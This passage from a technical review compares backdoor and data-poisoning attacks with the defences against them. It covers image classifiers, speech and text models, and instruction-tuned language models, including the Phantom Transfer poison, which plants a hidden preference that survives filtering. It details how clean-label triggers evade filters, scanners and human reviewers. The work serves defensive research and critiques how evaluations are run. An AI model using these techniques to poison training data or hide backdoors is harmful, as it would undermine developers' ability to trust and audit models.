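| Feature-space | Latent backdoor | 99.1% | 54.4% | 15.5% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Feature-space | Composite | 90.6% | 77.3% | 38.8% | 33.1% | 29.8% |

Which attacks are hardest to remove depends on the defence. NAD removed BadNets easily and did worst against attacks on deep features, especially feature collision. Fine-pruning barely reduced the ASR of BadNets but almost halved that of the label-consistent attack. ABL nearly eliminated feature collision but had more trouble with Blend, which NAD handled well.

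ABL reduced SIG's success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10. This counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that Blend and SIG are hard for ABL because their triggers merge with the background and look like natural features of a picture, though the explanation may be true of Blend.

The clean-label attacks were the easiest group on average for all four defences. One possible reason is the amount of poison, but it is unclear how much clean-label poison the defences faced. The listed rate of 10% would poison the whole target class on CIFAR-10. That rate cannot apply literally to SIG on the other datasets, because an average class holds about 8% of the images in the 12-class ImageNet subset and about 2% of the traffic signs. The rate is uncertain even on CIFAR-10, where a model that had lost a whole class, as in Turner and colleagues' extreme test, would probably have a clean accuracy of about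 80%. The reported figures for the two clean-label attacks are 83% and 84%.

In a second experiment with a listed rate of 1%, SIG had an ASR of 62% without a defence and the label-consistent attack had 54%, while the four dirty-label attacks all stayed above 97%. ABL reduced the ASR of the two clean-label attacks to 0.01% and 0%, respectively, and that of the dirty-label attacks to between 3% and 13%. Its success against those clean-label attacks therefore does not seem to depend on the higher rate. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test for the other three defences.

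Changing the dataset also changed the ranking. SIG's attack success rate after MCR was 0.1% on CIFAR-10 but 34% on traffic signs, and Dynamic's rate after NAD rose from 23% to 69%.

They also tried using Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures to pick out poisoned images. Both were precise on BadNets and Trojan but poor on Blend, Dynamic, SIG and the label-consistent attack. Qi and colleagues, who used far less poison, found that Spectral Signatures removed 94% of the label-consistent poison. The difference makes sense if poison made up much of the target class in the earlier test, since these filters are designed for cases where it is a minority.

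Li and colleagues tested a defence for a customer who has only the finished model. They used Neural Cleanse with 500 clean images to recover triggers, then made the model unlearn them. This reduced the success rate of BadNets to 0.1% and of SIG to 3.2%. Neural Cleanse can therefore help against SIG, even though it was designed to find small patches and SIG's stripes cover the whole image.

### BackdoorBench

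Separate papers use different code, networks and poisoning rates, which makes their results hard to compare. Wu, Chen and colleagues addressed this in *BackdoorBench* (2022) by using a shared codebase to run eight attacks against nine defences. They tested five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%, on five networks and four datasets, which makes 8,000 combinations including the runs without a defence. Two of the eight attacks, SIG and the label-consistent attack, keep correct labels.

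Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) later expanded *BackdoorBench* to 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 pairings. They classify five of the attacks as keeping correct labels, although in the text they describe one of these, Marksman, as changing them.

A grid with fixed poisoning rates suits dirty-label attacks better than clean-label ones. The target class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, so an attacker who keeps the labels correct usually runs out of target-class images long before poisoning 10% of the training set.

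The benchmark also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Suppose two defences both reduce the ASR on triggered trucks to 2%. The model recognises 90% of the trucks after the first defence, but after the second it recognises only 40% and classifies most of the others as frogs. The two defences score equally well on ASR, but an attacker can still use the trigger to disrupt the second model.

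### Narcissus on CIFAR-100

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with about 15 defences, mostly recent ones. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and the full 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and attacked three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Of the five attacks, only Narcissus keeps correct labels. The others were BadNets, Blend, WaNet and AdvDoor, which uses an adversarial perturbation as the trigger on mislabelled images.

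The poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20% of the training set. On CIFAR-100, Narcissus could not go above 1% because that is the whole target class. Even 0.5% is half the class and many more images than the 25 Zeng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, yet the attack was weaker, with an average ASR between 47% on the transformer and 84% on ResNet-18. Narcissus failed on the other two datasets, where its ASR was below 2% even without a defence, so only the CIFAR-100 results are useful for comparing clean-label and dirty-label attacks.

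NAD and Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB), in which the developer plants a protective backdoor, cut the ASR of simple triggers there to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Neither removed Narcissus reliably. Across all attacks, each left an average ASR of 32% to 37% at the two lowest poisoning rates and 20% to 25% at the two highest. Narcissus appears only at the low rates, which may explain part of the difference.

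Meta-Sift, which tries to select a clean subset of the data, and AIBD, a repair method that draws on adversarial attacks, both stopped Narcissus but reduced clean accuracy to single digits. The best compromise was Trap and Replace, a 2022 method that confines the backdoor to part of the network and then replaces that part. It left an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. Without a defence, the averages over the four networks were about 69% and 80%.

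These losses came mainly from applying the defences, rather than from Narcissus. With no poison in the data, Trap and Replace gave an average accuracy of 55%, Meta-Sift 13% and AIBD 4%. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved some of them. The results therefore show how the published code performs on a new dataset without tuning, and may understate what the methods can do.

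Meta-Sift's performance depends heavily on the dataset. On ImageNet it was the only method that worked, with an accuracy of about 71% and an ASR below 1% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Most of the others either left the backdoor in place or made the model unusable. Defences could also fail against simple attacks. On CIFAR-100, a clustering defence preserved most clean accuracy, but BadNets still had an ASR of 94%.

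The choice of network also made a large difference. Averaged over the attacks on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate after Trap and Replace was about 7% on DenseNet-121 but 51% on the transformer.

The model scanners Neural Cleanse, BAN and Unicorn detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors on different networks but missed successful Narcissus ones. BAN looks for backdoors by adding noise to neurons, and Unicorn searches for several types of trigger. AdvDoor, like Narcissus, uses an optimised perturbation, so using one is not enough by itself to evade a scanner.

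Small differences between defences in these results may be due to chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied a lot for more than half of them.

### A decoy for the backdoor

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a defence that did much better on both kinds of attack. Like ABL, it builds on the observation that networks learn triggers quickly. It adds a small side branch that runs from the input almost directly to the last layer. The branch can learn a trigger but is too simple to learn much about birds or trucks. After training, the developer deletes the branch and keeps the main network.

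Let $P_o$ be the prediction of the original network and $P_h$ that of the side branch. During training, the combined model predicts

$$P = w_o P_o + w_h P_h, \qquad w_o = \frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)},$$

where $w_h = 1 - w_o$ and $E$ is entropy, which is high when a prediction is uncertain. The less certain branch gets more weight. If the side branch quickly learns some easy clean images, the main network therefore still has a chance to learn them. Four additional loss terms push the two branches towards different features and predictions, and encourage the side branch to keep what it learned first.

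The developer needs no trusted images, and training on CIFAR-10 took only about 27% longer than usual. Zhu and colleagues compared the method with ten others on six dirty-label and four clean-label attacks. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its last column averages clean accuracy over all ten attacks. PCBA is a 2025 clean-label attack that combines the choice of images with the design of the trigger.

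| Defence | What it does | BadNets | SIG | CL | Narcissus | PCBA | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 64.8% | 94.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| Fine-pruning | Removes idle neurons | 1.9% | 38.0% | 6.4% | 50.4% | 65.4% | 91.7% |
| NAD | Retrains with a fine-tuned teacher | 1.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 32.8% | 29.2% | 88.6% |
| ABL | Unlearns examples learned too fast | 0.7% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 41.7% | 62.5% | 83.7% |
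| ASD | Keeps re-sorting the data during training | 1.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 92.2% | 92.3% | 91.3% |
| V&B | Uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 13.4% | 92.9% |
| PDB | Plants a protective backdoor | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 81.7% |
| ESTI | Gives suspicious examples a harmless label | 0% | 92.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.2% |
| Decoy shortcut | Traps the trigger in a side branch | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 93.4% |

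The defences seem to do better against older clean-label attacks. Most coped with SIG and the label-consistent attack, both from 2019, but left a substantial backdoor with Narcissus or PCBA. ASD, the clearest case, reduced eight of the ten attacks to below 7% and had little effect on the other two. A paper that tested ASD only on the older clean-label attacks could have correctly reported that it handled them as well as it handled BadNets.

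ESTI and ABL are exceptions. ESTI removed both of the newer attacks but failed on SIG. ABL did worst on Dynamic, a dirty-label attack, where the ASR was 94%.

All of these tests used heavy poisoning. The default rate was 10%, and for SIG and the label-consistent attack Zhu and colleagues poisoned half of the target class. With a tenth of the class poisoned and no defence, SIG had an ASR of 48% and the label-consistent attack 2%, so there would have been little to defend against. Testing at much lower rates matters more for Narcissus, which can succeed with 25 poisoned images.

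The decoy's results are the best in the table, but they depend on its design. The ASR for WaNet on a small network was 1.3% with two blocks of layers in the side branch, but above 80% with one or three. The label-consistent attack's ASR stayed below 3% in each case. SIG's ASR rose from 0% to 81% without the loss term that makes the side branch keep what it has learned. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so they cannot tell whether they have chosen the right design.

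An ASR of 0% may also make the cleaned model look safer than it is, because the trigger might still cause errors other than the one the attacker wanted. In one example, the main network assigned a BadNets training image, with almost complete confidence, to a class that was neither its true class nor the target. The loss terms encourage this by pushing the main network away from the side branch's answer. Robust accuracy would show whether the trigger still causes such errors, but Zhu and colleagues measured only ASR and clean accuracy.

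Zhu and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks. Each optimises the trigger on a surrogate model, either to make poisoned images slower to learn, to keep the side branch from learning them, or to make their features resemble those of clean images. The decoy reduced all three to an ASR below 2%. They attribute this to the optimised triggers transferring poorly to a newly trained network. If so, the attacks might also have done badly against an undefended victim, so the result is weaker evidence for the defence.

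### The same defence in different papers

Some of these results contradict the 2021 ones. Li and colleagues found that fine-pruning left BadNets with an ASR of 99.98% on WRN-16-1, a small network. Zhu and colleagues reported 5.6% with the same network, dataset and poisoning rate. On ResNet-18, fine-pruning also did better on BadNets than on the label-consistent attack, the opposite of the earlier result.

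ABL's results for SIG vary just as much. On traffic signs, again with WRN-16-1, the 2021 figure was 5% and the 2026 figure was 100%. Zhu and colleagues also report 98% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6% on CIFAR-10.

A defence can fail on attack success rate (ASR) with one architecture and on accuracy with another. Against SIG on ResNet-18, ESTI left the ASR at 92% and accuracy at 91%. On the closely related PreActResNet-18, it cut the ASR to 0%, but accuracy fell to 44%.

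The papers do not explain these differences. The pruning results could depend on how many neurons each team removed, and Li and colleagues trained their backdoored models without data augmentation. Whatever the cause, a single paper's ranking of attacks by difficulty is weak evidence about the attacks themselves. Each team was also promoting its own new defence and ran the competing methods itself.

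### Two known poisoned images

Most defences that use trusted data require images that someone has verified as clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (October 2026) point out in *SAGE* that a careful inspection may also find some poisoned images. Their defence uses both kinds of image. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the defender has two verified clean images from each class and two confirmed poisoned ones.

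The defender first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, so the poison cannot influence it. Each image in the suspect dataset then gets the score

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of image $i$ and verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes images that score at least 0.5.

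Two poisoned examples can outweigh 20 clean ones, but only if the image is clearly more similar to the poisoned ones. Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is about 0.57, so SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to the clean examples is 0.8 instead, the score falls to 0.27 and SAGE keeps the image.

Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors, poisoning 10% of the target class in each. One was Narcissus. The other three used Wicked Oddities, Nguyen and colleagues' method for selecting which images to poison. Their triggers were a patch, a blended pattern and SIG's sine wave.

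| Defence | Narcissus | Selected images, patch | Selected images, blend | Selected images, SIG | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93–95% |
| Activation Clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| Confusion Training | 10% | 81% | 57% | 76% | 91–95% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |

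Of the four attacks, every defence did best against Narcissus, though it defeated many of the methods tested in the other studies. A simple patch was one of the hardest attacks for Activation Clustering and SPECTRE when the attacker chose which images to poison. On the three attacks that select images, SAGE gave the best balance between ASR and accuracy, but the model still assigned between a quarter and a half of triggered images to the target class. FLARE had the lowest ASR on those attacks, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy.

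The number of poisoned images probably explains much of the result for Narcissus. SPECTRE and Confusion Training found none of its poison in *ASSET*'s tests, which used 25 poisoned images, compared with 500 here. More poison can make an attack stronger but also easier to find, so a defence that removes Narcissus at one poisoning rate may miss it at another.

SAGE also did well against clean-label attacks that target a single photograph, including feature collision and two later methods, gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poison in feature space. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, left an ASR of 5% or less, and deleted no more than 2% of the training set. EPIC, which drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, sometimes matched this ASR, but it deleted about 40% of the data when defending against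 gradient matching.

The low ASR for feature collision is less impressive because the attack succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials without a defence. The deep k-NN filter also kept ASR at 10% or less, even though it found fewer than a quarter of the poisoned images, whereas Peri and colleagues had reported that the same method found 799 out of 800. ASR does not show how well a filter detects poisoned images, because an attack may fail after losing only some of them.

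The main difficulty with SAGE is getting the two poisoned examples. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the correctly labelled poisoned images. The defender therefore needs a better way to inspect images, or must have already investigated an attack. An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike, so two examples would reveal little about the others. Han and colleagues discuss this possibility but did not test it, and they ran no dirty-label attacks.

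### Defence types and attack families

The final table combines these results with those of Qi, Zeng, Cheng and their colleagues. It shows the ASR after each defence on CIFAR-10, except for the scanner's result on BadNets, which comes from CIFAR-100. A range means the studies' results differ, often because they used different networks or amounts of poison. A dash means none of these studies gives a figure. The DFST figures for the repair methods and ABL come from Li and colleagues, who trained on DFST's poisoned images but did not give the attacker control of training.

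| Type of defence | Example | BadNets (dirty-label) | CL (clean-label) | Narcissus (clean-label) | DFST (feature-level) | Adaptive-Patch (feature-level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on deep features | SPECTRE | 0.8% | 1.6% | 12% | – | 1–95% |
| Filter that retrains to expose poison | Confusion Training | – | – | 10% | – | 1.4% |
| Comparison with known poison | SAGE | – | – | 13% | – | – |
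| Unlearning during training | ABL | 0.7–3% | 0–3% | 42–98% | 5% | – |
| Decoy during training | Decoy shortcut | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | – | – |
| Repair by pruning | Fine-pruning | 2–100% | 6–55% | 50–91% | 78% | – |
| Repair by retraining | NAD | 2–4% | 3–16% | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Model scanner | Neural Cleanse | Detected | – | Missed | Missed | – |

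## Speech, text and generated training data

Almost all the results so far come from image classifiers. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on training loss and Activation Clustering on deep features. Every network has both, so a developer can also run these defences on recordings or sentences. Other defences make assumptions that depend on pixels, since Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch and JPEG compression removes fine detail that a sentence doesn't have.

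### One benchmark for images, audio and text

*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared toolkit for testing defences on images, speech and text. Its published comparison uses the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a set of spoken commands, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The table shows the range of ASR over four attacks on each dataset, with a tenth of the training data poisoned.

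| Defence | Images | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83–100% | 92–96% | 95–100% |
| Fine-tuning on trusted data | 3–9% | 0–31% | 18–50% |
| Fine-pruning | 2–41% | 1–58% | 0–100% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 0–2% | 26–99% (three attacks) | 18–100% |
| Neural Cleanse, then repair | 0–6% (three attacks) | Not run | Not run |

Plain fine-tuning carried over best, probably because it assumes only that the defender has trusted examples and that the backdoor fades with further training. Fine-pruning failed on text because the toolkit prunes batch normalisation layers, which BERT, the language model in the test, does not have. Accuracy fell to 51%, about chance level, so the result does not show whether text backdoors use idle neurons. Anti-Backdoor Learning also did badly on text, with accuracy below 50%. On images, its low ASR came with an accuracy of 25–59%, against about 77% without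 a defence.

Activation Clustering seems to have performed poorly on all three kinds of data, although Yu and colleagues describe it as promising. It found between a third and a half of the poison, and only about 9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. When a tenth of the data is poisoned, flagging examples at random would be about as precise. The heavy poisoning may partly explain these results, because the method relies on poison being a minority of the target class. The audio dataset has 35 classes, so mislabelled poison amounting to a tenth of the set would outnumber the clean examples in an average target class.

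The toolkit includes Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on images, but the published comparison does not. Evidence about clean-label attacks on other types of data comes from separate studies.

### Speech commands

A recording is a continuous signal, like a photograph, so an attacker can change it slightly without changing what a listener hears. Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, used this to adapt Turner and colleagues' attack to spoken-language understanding, the task of working out what a speaker wants a device to do. Their dataset has about 30,000 short commands such as "activate the kitchen lights". The attacker takes recordings labelled "deactivate", perturbs them so that a surrogate model classifies them as "activate", adds a short car horn and keeps the labels. The victim's model should then classify "activate" commands as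 "deactivate" when they contain the horn.

As with images, the attack needed more poisoned data when the labels were correct. With wrong labels, poisoning 2% of the eligible recordings gave an ASR of 99.5%. With correct labels, the ASR was 21% at 5% poisoning and 97% at 10%. Poisoning the recordings that were hardest for the surrogate to classify raised the ASR at 5% to 79.5%. The horn also had to be fairly loud. When its amplitude in the training data was a tenth of the usual level, the ASR was only 6%, so a person listening to successfully poisoned recordings could probably hear it.

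Li Xinyuan and colleagues tried two defences that other researchers had designed for adversarial perturbations. The first is a classifier that detects perturbed recordings so that the developer can delete them before training. The second is a denoiser that tries to remove the perturbation but keeps the recording. The last column shows the results if the developer deletes every poisoned recording and nothing else.

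| Share of eligible recordings poisoned | No defence | Filter | Denoiser | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 1.1% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 99.7% | 23.7% | 87.3% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 17.0% | 58.5% | 4.5% |

The filter did well at the two lower poisoning rates even though it was a mediocre detector. Given one poisoned and one clean recording, it would rank the poisoned one as more suspicious only 66–78% of the time, depending on the rate. Removing part of the poison may have left too little for the attack to work.

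The denoiser leaves the horn in place, so if it works perfectly, the result is an ordinary "deactivate" recording with a horn. Like an unaltered bird image with a plain patch, this attack should need many poisoned examples to work, which fits the higher attack success rate at higher poisoning rates.

Single runs are unreliable here. The best attack at a low rate poisoned 1.5% of the eligible recordings and had an ASR of 99.3%, but ten runs with different random seeds averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Ten runs of the denoiser at the 10% rate averaged 46.9%, compared with the 82.1% in the table. The attacker did not know about either defence, but both defences were trained on other speech datasets and might have improved if retrained on these commands.

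### What a correct label means for a sentence

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has no equivalent faint perturbation for text, because replacing or adding even one word is visible and can change the meaning. Many image defences designed to detect such perturbations therefore have nothing to detect in text.

In a clean-label attack on text, the label must still be correct after the attacker changes the sentence. Kirci and Gursoy give the example of a message full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech", which would expose a dirty-label attack. A clean-label attacker using that label starts with a harmless message and must keep it harmless. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty, since the trigger has to fit the text without distorting its meaning.

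Some attacks that researchers call clean-label fail this test. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) asked seven students to judge the sentiment of poisoned film reviews. One attack, SynBkd, rewrites sentences to follow a fixed grammatical pattern. It turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there." The students' majority verdict matched the label for only 18% of SynBkd's sentences, compared with 93% for clean reviews. Wrong labels may therefore explain much of SynBkd's success. An automatic measure of paraphrase quality still gave it a high score, so human readers are needed to check whether poisoned text is correctly labelled.

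You and Lowd also proposed AttrBkd, which rewrites sentences to give them one subtle stylistic trait, and compared it with earlier attacks. They poisoned 5% of the data and trained RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, to classify reviews. Among the defences, CUBE looks for clusters in deep features during training, while BadActs and MDP work when the model is in use.

| Attack | Trigger | Label fits | ASR, no defence | CUBE | BadActs | MDP |
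|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addsent | A fixed phrase | 69% | 95.7% | 95.2% | 60.9% | 80.2% |
| SynBkd | A grammatical pattern | 18% | 80.6% | 22.0% | 40.5% | 38.6% |
| LLMBkd | Biblical style | 87% | 99.6% | 6.0% | 42.7% | 78.3% |
| AttrBkd | Old-fashioned wording | 93% | 99.7% | 43.5% | 79.5% | 87.1% |

According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), CUBE has little effect on clean-label poison, but these results are more mixed. CUBE nearly stopped the biblical style, whose labels mostly fit the text, and did nothing against Addsent, whose labels fit less often. It had much more trouble removing a subtler version of the old-fashioned style than the full biblical one. Latent separation still seems a reasonable assumption for text, but the separation depends more on the trigger than on the label.

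Four other defences, including ONION and STRIP, did not reduce the ASR. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. This makes sense if the trigger is a nonsense word, but a style trigger affects the whole sentence and leaves no odd word to delete.

Human inspection worked better than it does for images. When the students knew what to look for, they missed 22% of the Addsent sentences, 36% of the biblical ones and 45% of those with old-fashioned wording. The task was easier than checking a real dataset, because half the sentences they saw were poisoned.

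### Poison that never mentions the trigger

A developer who searches the training data for a suspected trigger phrase may not find the poison. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made "James Bond: No Time to Die" a trigger for positive sentiment using training sentences that shared no words with the phrase. The attacker chooses poison by its estimated effect on training, as in Sleeper Agent, but has to replace whole words instead of adjusting pixels.

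With 50 of these sentences in a training set of about 67,000, the model classified 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. The figure was 100% with 50 sentences that did contain the phrase. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 points in either case.

The attack hides the trigger, but a reader can see that some labels are wrong. One poisoned sentence ends "is a big fat waste of time" and is labelled "positive". Others are barely English. The attack is therefore a text counterpart to Hidden Trigger only in that it hides the trigger, and someone who read the poisoned sentences would have good reason to delete them.

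Poisoned sentences are hard to find among thousands of others. Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training sentences by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. Inspecting the top 622 uncovered 18 of the 50 poisoned sentences, whereas inspecting the same number at random would find four or five. The ranking therefore helps, but genuine reviewers also write strange sentences.

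Ranking training sentences by how close their deep features were to those of misclassified sentences about the film worked better. It found 42 of the 50 poisoned sentences after 1,555 inspections, but the defender must already know the trigger. Before poisoning, many of the poisoned sentences were farther from the film sentences than ordinary training examples were, so feature collision cannot be the only reason the attack works. A defence that relies on poison lying close to its target in deep-feature space would miss some of it.

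Stopping the training early also helped, because the model learned the task faster than it learned the backdoor. Anti-Backdoor Learning is based on the opposite assumption. But a developer who cannot measure the attack success rate would not know when to stop.

### Instruction tuning

Developers teach language models to follow instructions by training them on examples that each pair an instruction with an answer. The answer acts as the label, so the closest equivalent of a clean-label attack uses answers that a reader would accept.

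Many defences have faced only the easier case. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, filter training examples by the gradient each one produces in the model's last layer. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values measure its strength in different directions. If $p_j$ is the share of the $j$th value among the $k$ largest, the score is

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j.$$

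The score is 0 if the gradient has only one direction and 1 if it spreads evenly over all $k$ directions. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example scores higher because training on it teaches the model both the normal task and the response to the trigger. Unlike a clustering method, the filter scores each example separately, so it does not depend on poisoned examples being a minority.

It reduced the ASR to 0% in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four attacks on Llama-2-7B, an open language model. CUBE did too, but its many false alarms reduced accuracy somewhat. ONION left the ASR above 80% in 11 of the 16. However, every poisoned answer ended by telling the reader to click a malicious link, which is as conspicuous as a wrong label on an image. A poisoned answer with nothing wrong in it might not affect the gradient in the same way.

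*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on training answers that look harmless. The attacker instructs a language model to favour some person, country or religion, has it write short answers to everyday requests, and removes any answer that visibly refers to the favourite. A typical remaining answer just puts a sentence into the passive voice. Models trained on these answers still pick up the preference. The main version of the attack has no trigger. ASR here means the share of 50 questions about favourites that the model answers with the attacker's choice.

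None of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the attack. In one test with Ronald Reagan as the favoured figure, the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini was 78% after Spectral Signatures, 82% after SPECTRE and 64% after Activation Clustering. Deleting a random tenth of the data also resulted in a 78% success rate.

This was a poor test of those three filters. The attacker had written every answer in the dataset, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The filters also used features from a separate sentence encoder rather than from a model trained on the poison, and Tran and colleagues rely on that training to amplify the signal.

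The other results are harder to explain away. Draganov and colleagues gave another language model a full description of the attack and asked it to find the poison, but it flagged at most 6% of the answers. Paraphrasing every answer lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 from 80% to 60% for Reagan, and from 50% to 44% for the United Kingdom.

They also made a backdoor version, in which mentioning Reagan makes the model favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned, and the attack again survived both rewriting and filtering by the informed model. Direct questioning exposed the version without a trigger every time, but it also raised false alarms in 30% of checks on a clean model. It worked much less well on the backdoored models. An auditor who does not know the trigger may never ask a question that includes it.

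*HalluProbe* (2026) presents a detector for models that handle both pictures and text. The detector amplifies a model's hallucinations to expose the attacker's target output. The paper suggests that this approach may also work on clean-label backdoors, since they too tie a trigger to a particular output.

### Generated training images

Developers with few photographs can use an image generator to make more, a practice called generative data augmentation. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who tampers with the generated pictures. They used small datasets, such as a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 photographs per class, and generated four variants of each photograph. The attacker poisoned a fifth of the target class.

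Existing clean-label attacks mostly became weaker on generated images. Over six datasets, the average attack success rate fell from 25% to 18% for Narcissus and from 23% to 8% for COMBAT, which trains a network to produce the trigger. Both attacks were already weak because Xiang and colleagues required the changes to be invisible.

They attribute the drop to the generated images being too easy to classify with the trigger added, which would fit Turner and colleagues' account. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, a clean model gave the correct class an average probability of 0.33 for poisoned photographs and 0.45 for poisoned generated images. But on a dataset of pets the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.29 and 0.30, and the ASR of Narcissus still fell from 32% to 11%, so something else must contribute.

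The InvLBA attack changes the generator's internal representation of an image before the generator finishes it, so the trigger becomes part of the image. Twenty people tried to pick the poisoned image out of groups of five and were wrong 80% of the time, the error rate expected from random guessing.

DataElixir, a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove triggers and restore clean features, weakened the attack without stopping it:

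| Dataset | ASR before purification | ASR after purification |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 version | 98.27% | 78.28% |
| Ten-class ImageNet version | 72.44% | 51.20% |
| CelebA version (faces) | 97.56% | 81.50% |

Purification relies on a diffusion model treating the trigger as foreign to the image. That is plausible for a patch or pixel pattern, but InvLBA's trigger itself comes from a diffusion model, which may be why so much of it survives. Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoored models on all three datasets, as it had with Narcissus and DFST, whose triggers also affect the whole image.

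Xiang and colleagues report results for only these two defences, and neither uses the original photographs as trusted data. The attacker alters only generated pictures, so the originals are clean if they came from a trustworthy source. The CIFAR-10 version has 1,000 of them, and Confusion Training can work with fewer trusted images than that, so it would be a natural defence to try next.

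## What makes such a test fair

Most published defences have faced easier tests than these. Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. A typical paper uses three datasets and one to five attacks, most often BadNets and Blend. Researchers largely overlook clean-label attacks, although one of them, SIG, is among the five attacks they use most. Only nine of the papers report any measure of how well the attacks hide.

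The survey by Abad and colleagues is inconsistent on two points. They write in the introduction that over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, but in the conclusion that 73% were evaluated only on those two. The first version is more plausible, since most papers use three datasets. They also write in the introduction that researchers almost never test a defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows how it works, yet they count 58% of the papers as considering such an attacker. The count is better evidence than the remark, but it does not measure how strong the adaptive attacks were.

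### Attacks that fail without a defence

When Abad and colleagues ran Narcissus on MNIST with no defence, its attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.07% and 0.17%, so even a defence that did nothing would have appeared to stop it. The same applies to AdvDoor, whose ASR on MNIST was at most 6%. A scanner that finds no backdoor in one of these models is probably right, so counting that result as a miss would be unfair. Abad and colleagues left failed attacks like these out of their comparisons, but many of the papers they surveyed do not report the ASR without a defence, so readers cannot check whether the attacks worked.

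A failed attack can also look well hidden. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten attacks leave in images, deep features and weights. With 0.3% of CIFAR-100 poisoned, Adaptive-Patch had a silhouette score of 0.06, compared with 0.46 for BadNets, which suggests that its poison blends in much better. But its ASR was only 3%. The model had hardly learned the backdoor, so there was little to make it separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

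### Equal amounts of poison

A clean-label attack that poisons only the target class, such as Narcissus, can poison no more images than that class contains. With classes of equal size, the limit is 10% of the training set on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100, 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.1% on the full ImageNet. Researchers most often use rates of 1% and 5%. A test at 5% can therefore include Narcissus only on CIFAR-10, but it can include BadNets, which also poisons images from other classes, on all four datasets.

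Tajalli and colleagues ran into this limit. They poisoned 5% of the training set for most attacks, but only 0.7% for the clean-label ones on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, that meant 2,500 poisoned images for BadNets and 350 for Narcissus. Those 350 were still 70% of the target class, so calling the attack light would be misleading.

They also tested both attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 150 images each. BadNets had an ASR of 99.8% and Narcissus 33%. Both attacks can use the same rate if it is low enough, but the clean-label attack may then be too weak to test a defence properly. It is more informative to run each attack at several rates, starting with the lowest at which it works reliably without a defence. A paper should then give the number of poisoned images as well as their share of the training set and of the target class.

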